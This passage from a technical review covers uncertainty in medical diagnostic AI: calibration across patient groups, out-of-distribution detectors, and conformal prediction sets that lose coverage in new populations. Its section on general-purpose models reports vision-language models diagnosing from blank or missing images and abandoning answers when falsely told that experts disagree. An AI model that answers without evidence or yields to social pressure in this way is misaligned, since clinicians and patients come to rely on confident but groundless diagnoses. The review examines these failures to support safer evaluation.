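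But the reply fails for emergency admissions and perhaps for kidney failure, where AUROC was clearly lower and there was no warning. The emergency result is hard to interpret because these patients make up 87% of the Boston data, so leaving them out also left the models with very little to learn from. In the eICU data, where emergency admissions were under 3% of the total, their AUROC was about 0.82. For kidney failure, AUROC may have dropped partly because the patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

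The number of features on which a group differs from other patients does not show whether that group needs a warning. Planned admissions in Boston differed from other patients on 64% of features and did better than average. With tens of thousands of stays, even a tiny difference in average heart rate is statistically significant, so two groups can differ on most features and still overlap almost completely.

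Even where AUROC held up, the predicted risks may have been wrong. A model trained mostly on emergencies could overestimate the risk of death for every planned admission. Before accepting that a group needs no warning, a hospital has to check the model on patients from that group whose outcomes are known.

### Calibration by skin tone

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines which patients a model's confidence is wrong for. It tests the three best entries in a 2020 melanoma competition on 603 lesions that a New York cancer centre had collected separately. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.850 for the winner, from 0.949 to 0.819 for the runner-up and from 0.953 to 0.704 for the third. The winner, an ensemble of 90 trained networks, lost less accuracy than the others, but averaging many networks did not prevent the loss.

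To find out which patients received wrong probabilities, the researchers trained a second set of models to predict the winning model's errors from each patient's age, sex, skin type, lesion site and other information. If such a model can predict errors in cases it has not seen, some group's probabilities are too high or too low. The researchers then shuffled one variable at a time among the patients. If shuffling a variable makes the errors harder to predict, that variable helps identify the affected group.

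The winner's probabilities were miscalibrated for at least one group in both datasets, and apart from the prediction itself, age mattered most. Skin type was not an important factor, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Of the 603 lesions, only 22 (three of them melanomas) came from patients with type IV skin, and none came from patients with types V or VI. The researchers decline to draw strong conclusions about darker skin. The test also counted any miscalibration, however small, so it shows that the errors follow a pattern but not that they are large enough to affect care.

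### Foundation models

A foundation model is trained on far more images than an ordinary classifier, so fewer patients might look unlike its training data. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compared models pretrained on medical images with models pretrained on general images, using photographs of the retina, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Huang and Razavian left each foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer to make the diagnosis.

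Pretraining on the right kind of medical image gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on nearly every dataset. Temperature scaling helped some models, but the models that were worst calibrated before it were generally still the worst calibrated afterwards. So a hospital can't pick just any foundation model and expect to correct its confidence later. The comparison was between pretraining choices, so it doesn't show that a well-calibrated foundation model stays calibrated at another hospital.

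### Do general-purpose models admit doubt?

General-purpose models that answer in words can give responses outside a fixed list of diagnoses. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can write "I don't know" or that a photograph is too blurred to judge, but it may not do so when it should.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three models on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. Each model was asked for up to three diagnoses and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each. Across 318 cases, confidence in the first diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 for all three models and hardly varied. It was almost unrelated to dermatologists' confidence in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below 0.1 for both Gemini 3 Flash Preview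 and GPT-4o-mini.

Across all the listed diagnoses, those with higher confidence ratings agreed more often with the dermatologists' diagnoses. But even at the top rating of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same condition only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these mismatches reflect disagreement among the dermatologists. In a subset of 78 harder cases, one dermatologist's first choice appeared on either colleague's list only 58% of the time. Dolphin and Knowles chose cheap models and left out the stronger ones available at the time, so their results do not show how well the best models rate their own confidence.

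A more basic test is to remove the image. *Hearsay* (2026) describes vision-language models that give diagnoses even when they receive no image, which can happen in a hospital if software fails to retrieve a scan. The diagnoses varied with the patient's demographic details in the text. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the medical images in 60 Italian medical examination questions with a blank image. The model's responses mentioned the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions, but it usually answered anyway, declining only 4 to 6 of them.

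The same researchers tried to expose the unsupported answers by challenging them. When they falsely told the model that the consensus was against its answer, it changed its answer 94% of the time with the real image and 98% without it. When they expressed doubt without giving a reason, it changed its answer 63% of the time with the image and 52% without it. A clinician who challenged the model this way would have learned nothing about whether it had used the image. Of the 100 changes of answer the researchers examined, 99 were for the worse.

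Models can ignore the images they are given. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. Four models that did use the image still repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap. Another answered "yes" whatever the image showed. A medical model that received only the text of the questions was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the models that also received the images. A hospital can run the same test on a few hundred of its own cases. If the answers don't change, the model's confidence in them has little to do with the patient's X-ray.

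Offering "I don't know" as a choice does not solve the problem either. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added this option to multiple-choice medical questions and found that even highly accurate language models often failed to choose it when they were uncertain.

Missing training data may not be the whole explanation. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (2026) tested five freely available models on chest X-rays, of which 432 showed a collapsed lung. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432, while two others detected 38% and 67%. The answers from the two that failed listed the signs of a collapsed lung and described them as absent, with no expression of doubt. Yet a simple classifier trained on these two models' internal numbers could detect the collapsed lungs. The models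 had extracted the relevant information from the images, but their answers did not reflect it, so more training images might not fix this failure.

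## Detecting individual patients unlike the training data

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether it has learned enough about patients like the one being diagnosed, so a hospital may want a separate check on each image before anyone relies on the diagnosis. This check, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, looks for inputs of a kind absent from the training data. Near-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar skin disease, still resemble that data, while far-OOD inputs, such as a chest X-ray sent to the skin-lesion classifier by mistake, do not.

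### A score and a threshold

Nearly all detectors follow the rule set out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). They compute a score $s(x)$ for each input and flag the input if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Some papers reverse the sign, but here a high score always means unfamiliar. A hospital usually has few out-of-distribution images, so it sets the threshold using familiar ones, for example so that 95% of them score below it.

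Researchers judge detectors by two measures. One is AUROC, which here is the chance that an OOD input scores higher than a familiar one. The other is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

Papers call this second measure FPR95 or FPR@95, but they define it differently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and count the OOD inputs that also pass. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, treat OOD images as the positive cases but describe the threshold as the point where 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified.

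The definition can change the result greatly. Suppose the scores of familiar patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD patients follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.81. Flagging scores above −1.29 catches 95% of the OOD patients but also flags 90% of the familiar ones. Raising the threshold to 1.64 passes 95% of the familiar patients but misses 43% of the OOD ones. Two papers could therefore report error rates of 90% and 43% for the same detector.

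### How the main detectors work

| Detector | It flags an image when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The top probability is low | The model's output |
| Energy score | The scores that go into softmax are small | Those scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | The features are far from the average for every diagnosis | The model's features, plus averages and variances from the training data |
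| Nearest neighbours | Few training images have similar features | The model's features, plus the stored features of the training images |
| Density model | A second model rates the image as improbable | A second model trained on the training images |
| Reconstruction model | A second model rebuilds the image badly | A second model trained on the training images |
| Training with outliers | The retrained model has low confidence | Retraining, with example outliers |

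The simplest detector uses the confidence itself. If $p_k$ is the probability of diagnosis $k$, the score is

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

The energy score uses the numbers $f_k$ that go into softmax:

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between these numbers, while energy also depends on their size. An image that produces 2 and 0 gets a top probability of 0.88, and so does one that produces 12 and 10, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. Familiar images often produce large numbers, so the first image, which has the higher energy, is scored as less familiar, although ordinary training does not guarantee that this is right.

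Mahalanobis distance uses the features from which the network computes those numbers. The procedure is:

1. Run the training images through the network and record each image's list of features, $z$.
2. Average the lists for each diagnosis $c$ to get $\mu_c$.
3. Measure how widely the features vary around these averages, and how they vary together. This gives the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
4. For a new image, calculate the squared distance to the nearest average, giving less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot:

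$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

For example, suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A patient 4 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 4²/4 = 4. Another patient, only 2 units from the average on the second feature, has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. A threshold of 9 would flag only the second patient. If the features follow normal distributions, about one training patient in 22 is at least as far from the average on the first feature as the first patient, while only about one in 16,000 is at least as far out on the second feature as the second patient.

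An average can mislead when a diagnosis takes several forms. If melanomas on the back and on the soles form two clusters, their average lies between the clusters, where there may be no patients at all. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The choice of $k$ determines how many similar training patients a new patient needs to count as familiar. The referral clinic's data include 10 melanomas on dark skin. If those 10 have similar features and the other images are far from them, a new melanoma on dark skin will seem familiar with $k = 5$ and unfamiliar with $k = 50$.

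#### Density and reconstruction

A density model learns how probable each image is, $p(x)$, and the detector's score is $-\log p(x)$. Such models often rate images unlike the training data as more probable than familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tested one called GLOW on six collections of medical images. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 for classes left out of the same collection and 0.35, which is worse than guessing, for images from other collections, which should have been easier to detect.

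Li and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with an example in which each patient has a single measurement. It averages 0 in familiar patients and 2 in OOD patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An accurate density model of the familiar patients treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. But if the two groups are the same size, 88% of patients with a value of 2 are OOD, compared with fewer than 1% of those with a value of −2. A detector cannot learn this difference from familiar patients alone, because it depends on which values OOD patients tend to have.

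A reconstruction model adds noise to an image $x$ or compresses it, then rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. The score is the size of the error, such as $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The method assumes the model will rebuild unfamiliar things badly, but sometimes it rebuilds them well and the detector misses them. In tests by Abdi and colleagues, one such detector had average AUROCs of 0.76 for left-out classes and 0.77 for other collections. Their own method skips the rebuilding and measures how the image changes as the model adds noise in five steps. After pretraining on a large medical collection, it averaged 0.83 and 0.94 on the same two tests. It took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for the reconstruction method.

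#### Training with example outliers

The developer can also retrain the model to be unsure about a set of outliers, which are images that belong to none of its diagnoses. With $K$ diagnoses, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_\theta(k \mid x')\Bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With two diagnoses, a 98% answer on an outlier adds a penalty of 1.97, and a 50% answer adds 0.69, the lowest possible.

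How well outlier training works depends on the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice. In a separate test, outlier training improved the detection of most unseen kinds of object, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. A hospital that used it could therefore get better at flagging unfamiliar cases but make worse diagnoses on images from a new camera.

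The example outliers used to build a medical detector need to look like disease. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) used patches from the edges of known lesions, which are harder to tell from a lesion than plain background is. On tissue images, this reduced the false-alarm rate to 38%, compared with 51% for the best earlier method.

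### Red ink and black ink

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion, and a model trained without such images may misread the ink. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors caught red ink more easily than black, although red ink looks more like a lesion and so should be harder to detect. The study tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks drawn from skin images, chest X-rays and photographs of industrial parts. Its skin classifiers were trained on about 25,000 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. On skin images with ink, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, one of the detectors, was 31.5% higher for red than for black.

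The worked example above suggests why. The features of the training images vary a lot with colour, so black ink can move an image a long way in a high-variance direction. Mahalanobis distance then discounts most of the movement, as it does for the patient 4 units out. To test this, the researchers used colour charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour, then removed them from the features of the ink images. The gap between colours narrowed for several detectors. But the correlation between a direction's variance and its sensitivity to colour was only 0.47, so there may be other causes.

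The 31.5% figure is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone. Experiments with altered images give better evidence. When the researchers recoloured the charts, most detectors still did better on charts that matched the colour of a lesion. They also pasted small squares onto chest X-rays and tested a model that detects enlarged hearts. Hearts are bright on an X-ray, and AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the pattern reversed.

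On the real skin images, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, by 7.1 points with feature-based detectors and 1.5 points with confidence-based ones. Most feature-based detectors were still better on charts of a similar colour to the lesions, where 11 of the 17 had an AUROC above 0.85 and the best of the 13 confidence-based ones reached 0.76. All these results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in a hospital, because Anthony and colleagues picked the best settings separately for each kind of artefact, and a hospital does not know in advance which artefact will turn up.

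### Results on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, which they arranged into three benchmarks. One classifier recognises dividing cells on tissue slides, one identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI. The near-OOD images included other tumours and species, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. These are the near-OOD AUROCs for five of the detectors:

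| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy score | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Confidence was little better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, partly because it was sometimes higher on them than on familiar ones. When the surgical model identified a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs. On ordinary photographs, however, confidence-based detectors tended to do better than feature-based ones, so a hospital should not choose a detector based on its results on photographs.

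The researchers describe the winning method's result as potentially misleading. The method combines distances from many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, and learns how to weight them from OOD images. It almost perfectly detected tissue from a different species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and laboratory, so much of its success came from recognising equipment.

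#### Comparing a patient with data that cannot move

A nearest-neighbour detector needs the developer's training features at the hospital, which privacy rules or commercial secrecy may prevent. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, propose a decentralised method in which both sides keep their images. For each new image:

1. The developer copies the diagnostic network and gives it a new output, which estimates whether an image is the new one or a training image.
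2. The hospital trains this network briefly on the new image. The developer trains it on training images that have the same diagnosis as the model predicts for the new one.
3. They average the two sets of parameters, with a weight of 0.8 on the developer's and 0.2 on the hospital's.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network reliably picks out the new image and also classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.
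5. They count the rounds. An unfamiliar image is easy to separate from the training images, so a small number of rounds suggests that it is OOD.

The method had an average AUROC of 0.795 on skin images with rulers, chest X-rays with pacemakers and breast ultrasounds with text on them, compared with 0.740 for the best of seven other methods. On tissue images, it scored 0.983 for cases very different from the training data (far-OOD) but only 0.690 for cases closer to it (near-OOD). Each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, which would be acceptable for a biopsy but perhaps not in an emergency department. The method also requires the developer to keep a service running for as long as the hospital uses the model.

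### Testing a detector on groups of patients

A detector's success at flagging rulers, images of other organs or scans from other machines is weak evidence that it can flag unfamiliar kinds of patients. A ruler adds an object to the image, and a new scanner can change every pixel. An older patient photographed with the usual camera may differ from younger ones only slightly, in ways that overlap with normal variation. In the intensive-care experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, even detectors that caught corrupted records missed most of the patient groups left out of training. Unknown diseases are also hard to detect. Lai and colleagues tested eight earlier methods on a model trained on 40 skin conditions, using photographs of 158 other conditions as the OOD cases, and the best AUROC was 0.72.

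A developer can build a fairer test by leaving a group of patients out of the training data. If the group is patients over 75, the steps are:

1. Remove everyone over 75 from the data, then retrain the diagnostic model and refit the detector without them.
2. Test the detector on the patients over 75 and on younger patients who were also not in the training data. Match the two sets by camera, clinic and diagnosis, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising one of those instead.
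3. Set the threshold on a separate set of younger patients.
4. Report AUROC and the share of each set that the detector flags, together with the diagnostic model's accuracy on each set.
5. Repeat the test with other groups. Choose the detector's settings on some of the groups and report its results on the rest.

Testing a detector on an unfamiliar group requires leaving that group out of the training data, which is easy to get wrong. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the supposedly unfamiliar class, and obtained an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The training data for both the classifier and the detector had included memos. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. The study covers documents, text and photographs, not patients, but a medical team could easily make the same mistake, because leaving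 a group out properly means retraining the model.

The same design can simulate an underrepresented group. The developer puts 10 of the older patients back into the training data, then 100, then 1,000, and retrains each time. If the detector stops flagging older patients once 10 are included but the model is still inaccurate for them, the lack of a flag doesn't mean the model is reliable for that group.

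Balachandran also found that the information a detector needs is often present in the features. A simple classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar classes could separate them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors given only familiar examples did less well. Li and colleagues similarly found that, with photographs, keeping only the most relevant combinations of features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best combinations for one kind of OOD image were poor for others.

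So a hospital that knows which group is missing from the training data should identify those patients directly. The general clinic does not need a detector to find patients over 75, because their age is in the record, and staff can note a patient's skin type when they take the photograph. A detector is more useful for differences that nobody listed or recorded.

### How many flags are right

Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients are OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 30% of the others. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 are OOD and the detector flags 19 of them. It also flags 294 of the 980 familiar patients. The share of flags that are right is

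$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.98} = \frac{19}{313} \approx 6\%.$$

Clinicians would have to review almost a third of all patients to find those 19. Half the flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate were about 2%. A 30% false-alarm rate is optimistic for near-OOD patients. OpenMIBOOD's version of the rate averaged 51% for one-layer Mahalanobis distance and 92% for maximum softmax probability. At 51%, fewer than 4% of flags would be right.

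A higher threshold leaves fewer flagged patients to review but misses more OOD patients. At a threshold of 1.64, the detector with normally distributed scores flags 5% of familiar patients and 57% of OOD patients. If 20 of every 1,000 patients are OOD, it raises 49 false flags and about 11 correct ones, so 19% of flags are correct and about 9 OOD patients are missed.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common OOD patients are. If they made up 40% of the hospital's patients, the first detector would flag 380 of them and 180 others, so 68% of its flags would be correct. The hospital would then hardly need a detector for individual patients, because it would be using the model on the wrong population. Tests that compare whole groups of patients can reveal this sooner.

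Flagged images are harder to review because the score does not indicate what is unusual about them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on different kinds of OOD photographs. The detectors separated OOD images from familiar ones well, but their scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. A clinician reviewing 313 flagged images could not use the scores to tell which ones came from a dirty lens and which showed an unknown disease.

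### Unfamiliar patients and wrong diagnoses

An unfamiliar patient can still receive the right diagnosis. Suppose the model is wrong for 30% of the 20 OOD patients and 10% of the 980 familiar ones, which comes to 6 errors and 98 errors. A perfect OOD detector would flag 20 patients, 14 of them correctly diagnosed, and would miss 98 of the 104 errors. The hospital still has a reason to flag all 20, because it knows from testing that the model is wrong for about 10% of familiar patients, but without tests on the OOD patients it would not know whether their error rate was 10%, 30% or 60%.

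Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that existing detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different population. Feature-based detectors measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which of its known answers to choose. The researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in the training required the network to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

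Confidence-based detectors can also reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. Photographs that contained several objects produced low confidence, although they came from the same source as the training images. Across 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

Researchers disagree about whether better estimates of uncertainty would help. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states that OOD detection requires accurate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate would not be enough. With unlimited photographs of melanomas and benign lesions, every copy of the skin model in an ensemble would learn the same rule. Their predictions would then agree even on photographs of other skin diseases, so the ensemble would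 give no warning. In their test, epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detecting OOD images as the training data grew.

They also question whether detection is the right goal. A hospital would often prefer a model that works on images from a new scanner to one that flags them all. Separately, Anthony and colleagues argue for flagging unfamiliar images because an artefact can hide what the model needs to see, and a correct answer on such an image may be luck. In their tests, diagnostic accuracy was about 20 points lower on skin images with purple ink and 9 points lower with black ink, so a warning would have been useful. But across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink was only 0.39. The most harmful artefacts were therefore not reliably the easiest to detect, which supports the objection to detection as a goal.

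Balachandran partly defends detectors, arguing that some of their worst results come from faulty tests and disappear when the tests are better designed. A gap remained in the fair tests between the detectors and a classifier given examples of both classes, and Li and colleagues describe this same gap.

The most direct medical evidence comes from fetal ultrasound. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained 160 classifiers, five for each combination of four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty. The main task was to recognise which part of the fetus an image showed. The other three were to predict the scanner, the type of image and the mother's body mass index group. The researchers used each classifier's uncertainty to detect images from other sites, including an African collection from less advanced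 scanners.

The classifiers trained to recognise scanners were the best at detecting these unfamiliar images. But when the researchers used uncertainty to decide which images the main model should leave to a clinician, the model's remaining answers were generally more accurate if the uncertainty came from the classifiers trained on the main task. A hospital therefore needs to decide whether it wants to detect unfamiliar images or likely mistakes.

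*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting a model's answer only if two scores pass their own thresholds, one for how familiar the input is and one for how likely the answer is to be right. In tests on ordinary photographs, adding the familiarity score clearly helped with images very different from the training data, but only marginally with images closer to it. A hospital could use the familiarity score to stop an X-ray of the wrong body part from reaching the model. For an older or darker-skinned patient photographed with the usual camera, the hospital would still need to measure the model's accuracy on similar patients whose diagnoses are known.

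## Prediction sets and what happens to their guarantee in a new population

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses patients with known diagnoses to turn a model's probabilities into a prediction set. This is a list of diagnoses that should contain the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The share of sets that do contain it is called the coverage. Unlike the measures of uncertainty described so far, conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those with known diagnoses.

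### How to build a prediction set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the model did not learn from. These are the calibration cases, although the method only uses them to set a threshold and leaves the model's probabilities as they are.
2. Score each case by how little probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$. If the model gave it 80%, the score is 0.2.
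3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that scores at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q}\,\}.$$

Suppose the invented referral clinic has 99 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%. A lesion with an 80% chance of melanoma gets the set {melanoma}, and one with a 55% chance gets {melanoma, benign}. If the 90th smallest score were 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 70% to be included, and the second lesion would get an empty set.

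The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. Assume that the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, if no two scores are equal,

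$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model. Even a bad model reaches 90% coverage, but its sets are too large to be useful.

Sets are also less informative when there are few diagnoses to choose from. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways a two-diagnosis model could meet a 90% coverage guarantee. It could name only the correct diagnosis for 80% of patients, both diagnoses for 10% and only the wrong one for 10%. Or it could name both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the rest, which would make its sets worthless.

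### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee averages over all the calibration cases a hospital might have happened to collect. Any one collection gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For a 90% target, this works out as follows:

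| Calibration cases | Threshold | True coverage, for 95% of possible collections |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None exists, so every diagnosis is listed | 100% |
| 10 | The largest score | 69% to almost 100% |
| 99 | The 90th smallest score | 83% to 95% |
| 1,000 | The 901st smallest score | 88% to 92% |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose 95% of patients belong to a group with 91.5% coverage and the other 5% to a group with 61.5%. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 91.5% + 0.05 × 61.5% = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but nearly four in ten sets in the smaller group omit the true diagnosis. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of patient and still produce useful sets.

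Coverage can differ between diagnoses in the same way. Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on skin images of seven conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

Such differences make overall coverage sensitive to prevalence. Suppose that at the referral clinic, where 20% of lesions are melanomas, the sets contain the true diagnosis for every benign lesion but only half the melanomas. Coverage is 80% + 10% = 90%. At the general clinic, where 2% are melanomas, coverage rises to 98% + 1% = 99%, although the sets still omit half the melanomas. If a model were moved in the other direction, from low prevalence to high, its coverage would fall below the target.

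### Coverage on a second population

When the patient population changes, the argument about ranks no longer holds. If the model gives less probability to the true diagnosis in the new patients, more than 10% of their scores exceed the old threshold. The sets may not get larger to compensate, because the model may be just as confident as before.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. It trained five kinds of model to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. It set the thresholds for the prediction sets on 60 of those patients, then tested the sets on another 61 and on 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The target coverage was 90%.

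| Model | Coverage in Vellore | Coverage in Boston | Boston patients given exactly one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% |

Each Boston patient's set contained either one diagnosis or none, never both. About half of XGBoost's sets were empty, which a clinician might have taken as a warning, but the other models gave few or no empty sets. Logistic regression named one diagnosis for each of the 97 patients and was right for 23. Since 23 of the 97 had kidney disease, calling everyone ill would have achieved the same coverage.

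The study shows how badly the guarantee can fail but doesn't measure how large the failure usually is. Eniolade calls the Boston test a stress test and says it does not estimate performance in any real clinic. The 97 Boston patients come from a demonstration dataset meant for workshops. That dataset lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the patients in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston.

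The models' AUROC also fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, which a change in prevalence cannot explain. The fall is surprising because Eniolade diagnosed the Boston patients with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and creatinine was also an input to the models. A model that used it sensibly should have ranked these patients well, so problems in matching the two datasets may have contributed to the fall.

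Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, ran a more realistic test. They trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced), and set the thresholds on 366 photographs from the same Indian collection. With the score described above and a 90% target, one network's coverage was 90.5% on new photographs from that collection and 65.7% on 455 photographs from another Indian clinic. Its average set grew only from 1.2 to 1.4 grades, so set size gave little sign of the drop in coverage. A different network's coverage fell from 92% to 63% on a third collection of 1,744 photographs.

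The first network's coverage of severe disease (grade 3) was only 30% at the second clinic. This was the grade that the sets covered worst, and it was also much more common there, at 18% of images compared with about 5% of the training images. When Hasan and colleagues allowed only unbroken runs of grades, such as 2–3, coverage of severe disease rose to 71%, still well short of 90%, and the average set grew to 1.9 grades.

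Mehrtens and colleagues tested each kind of shift separately, using networks trained on tissue images from three medical centres to detect tumours. Coverage met its target on new images from those centres but not on images from two others. It also missed the target when the researchers kept the original centres and changed only the proportion of images with tumours.

*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports a more favourable result, from applying a lymphoma classifier to 789 samples from an outside dataset. The classifier alone was wrong about 129 of them, and conformal prediction marked 112 of these as uncertain. The value of this result depends on how many correct predictions it also marked, since marking every sample as uncertain would have caught all 129 errors. The shift may also have been mild, because a test on hundreds of samples only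 just detected a difference between the two datasets (p = 0.017).

### A COVID-19 case study without patients

The "COVID-19 case study" in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) uses business transactions from a supply chain, and the pandemic is only the source of the shift. Lee trained models on transactions from before February 2020, set the thresholds on those from February to July 2020 and tested the prediction sets on later ones. The eight tasks included predicting the payment terms and the sales office for an order.

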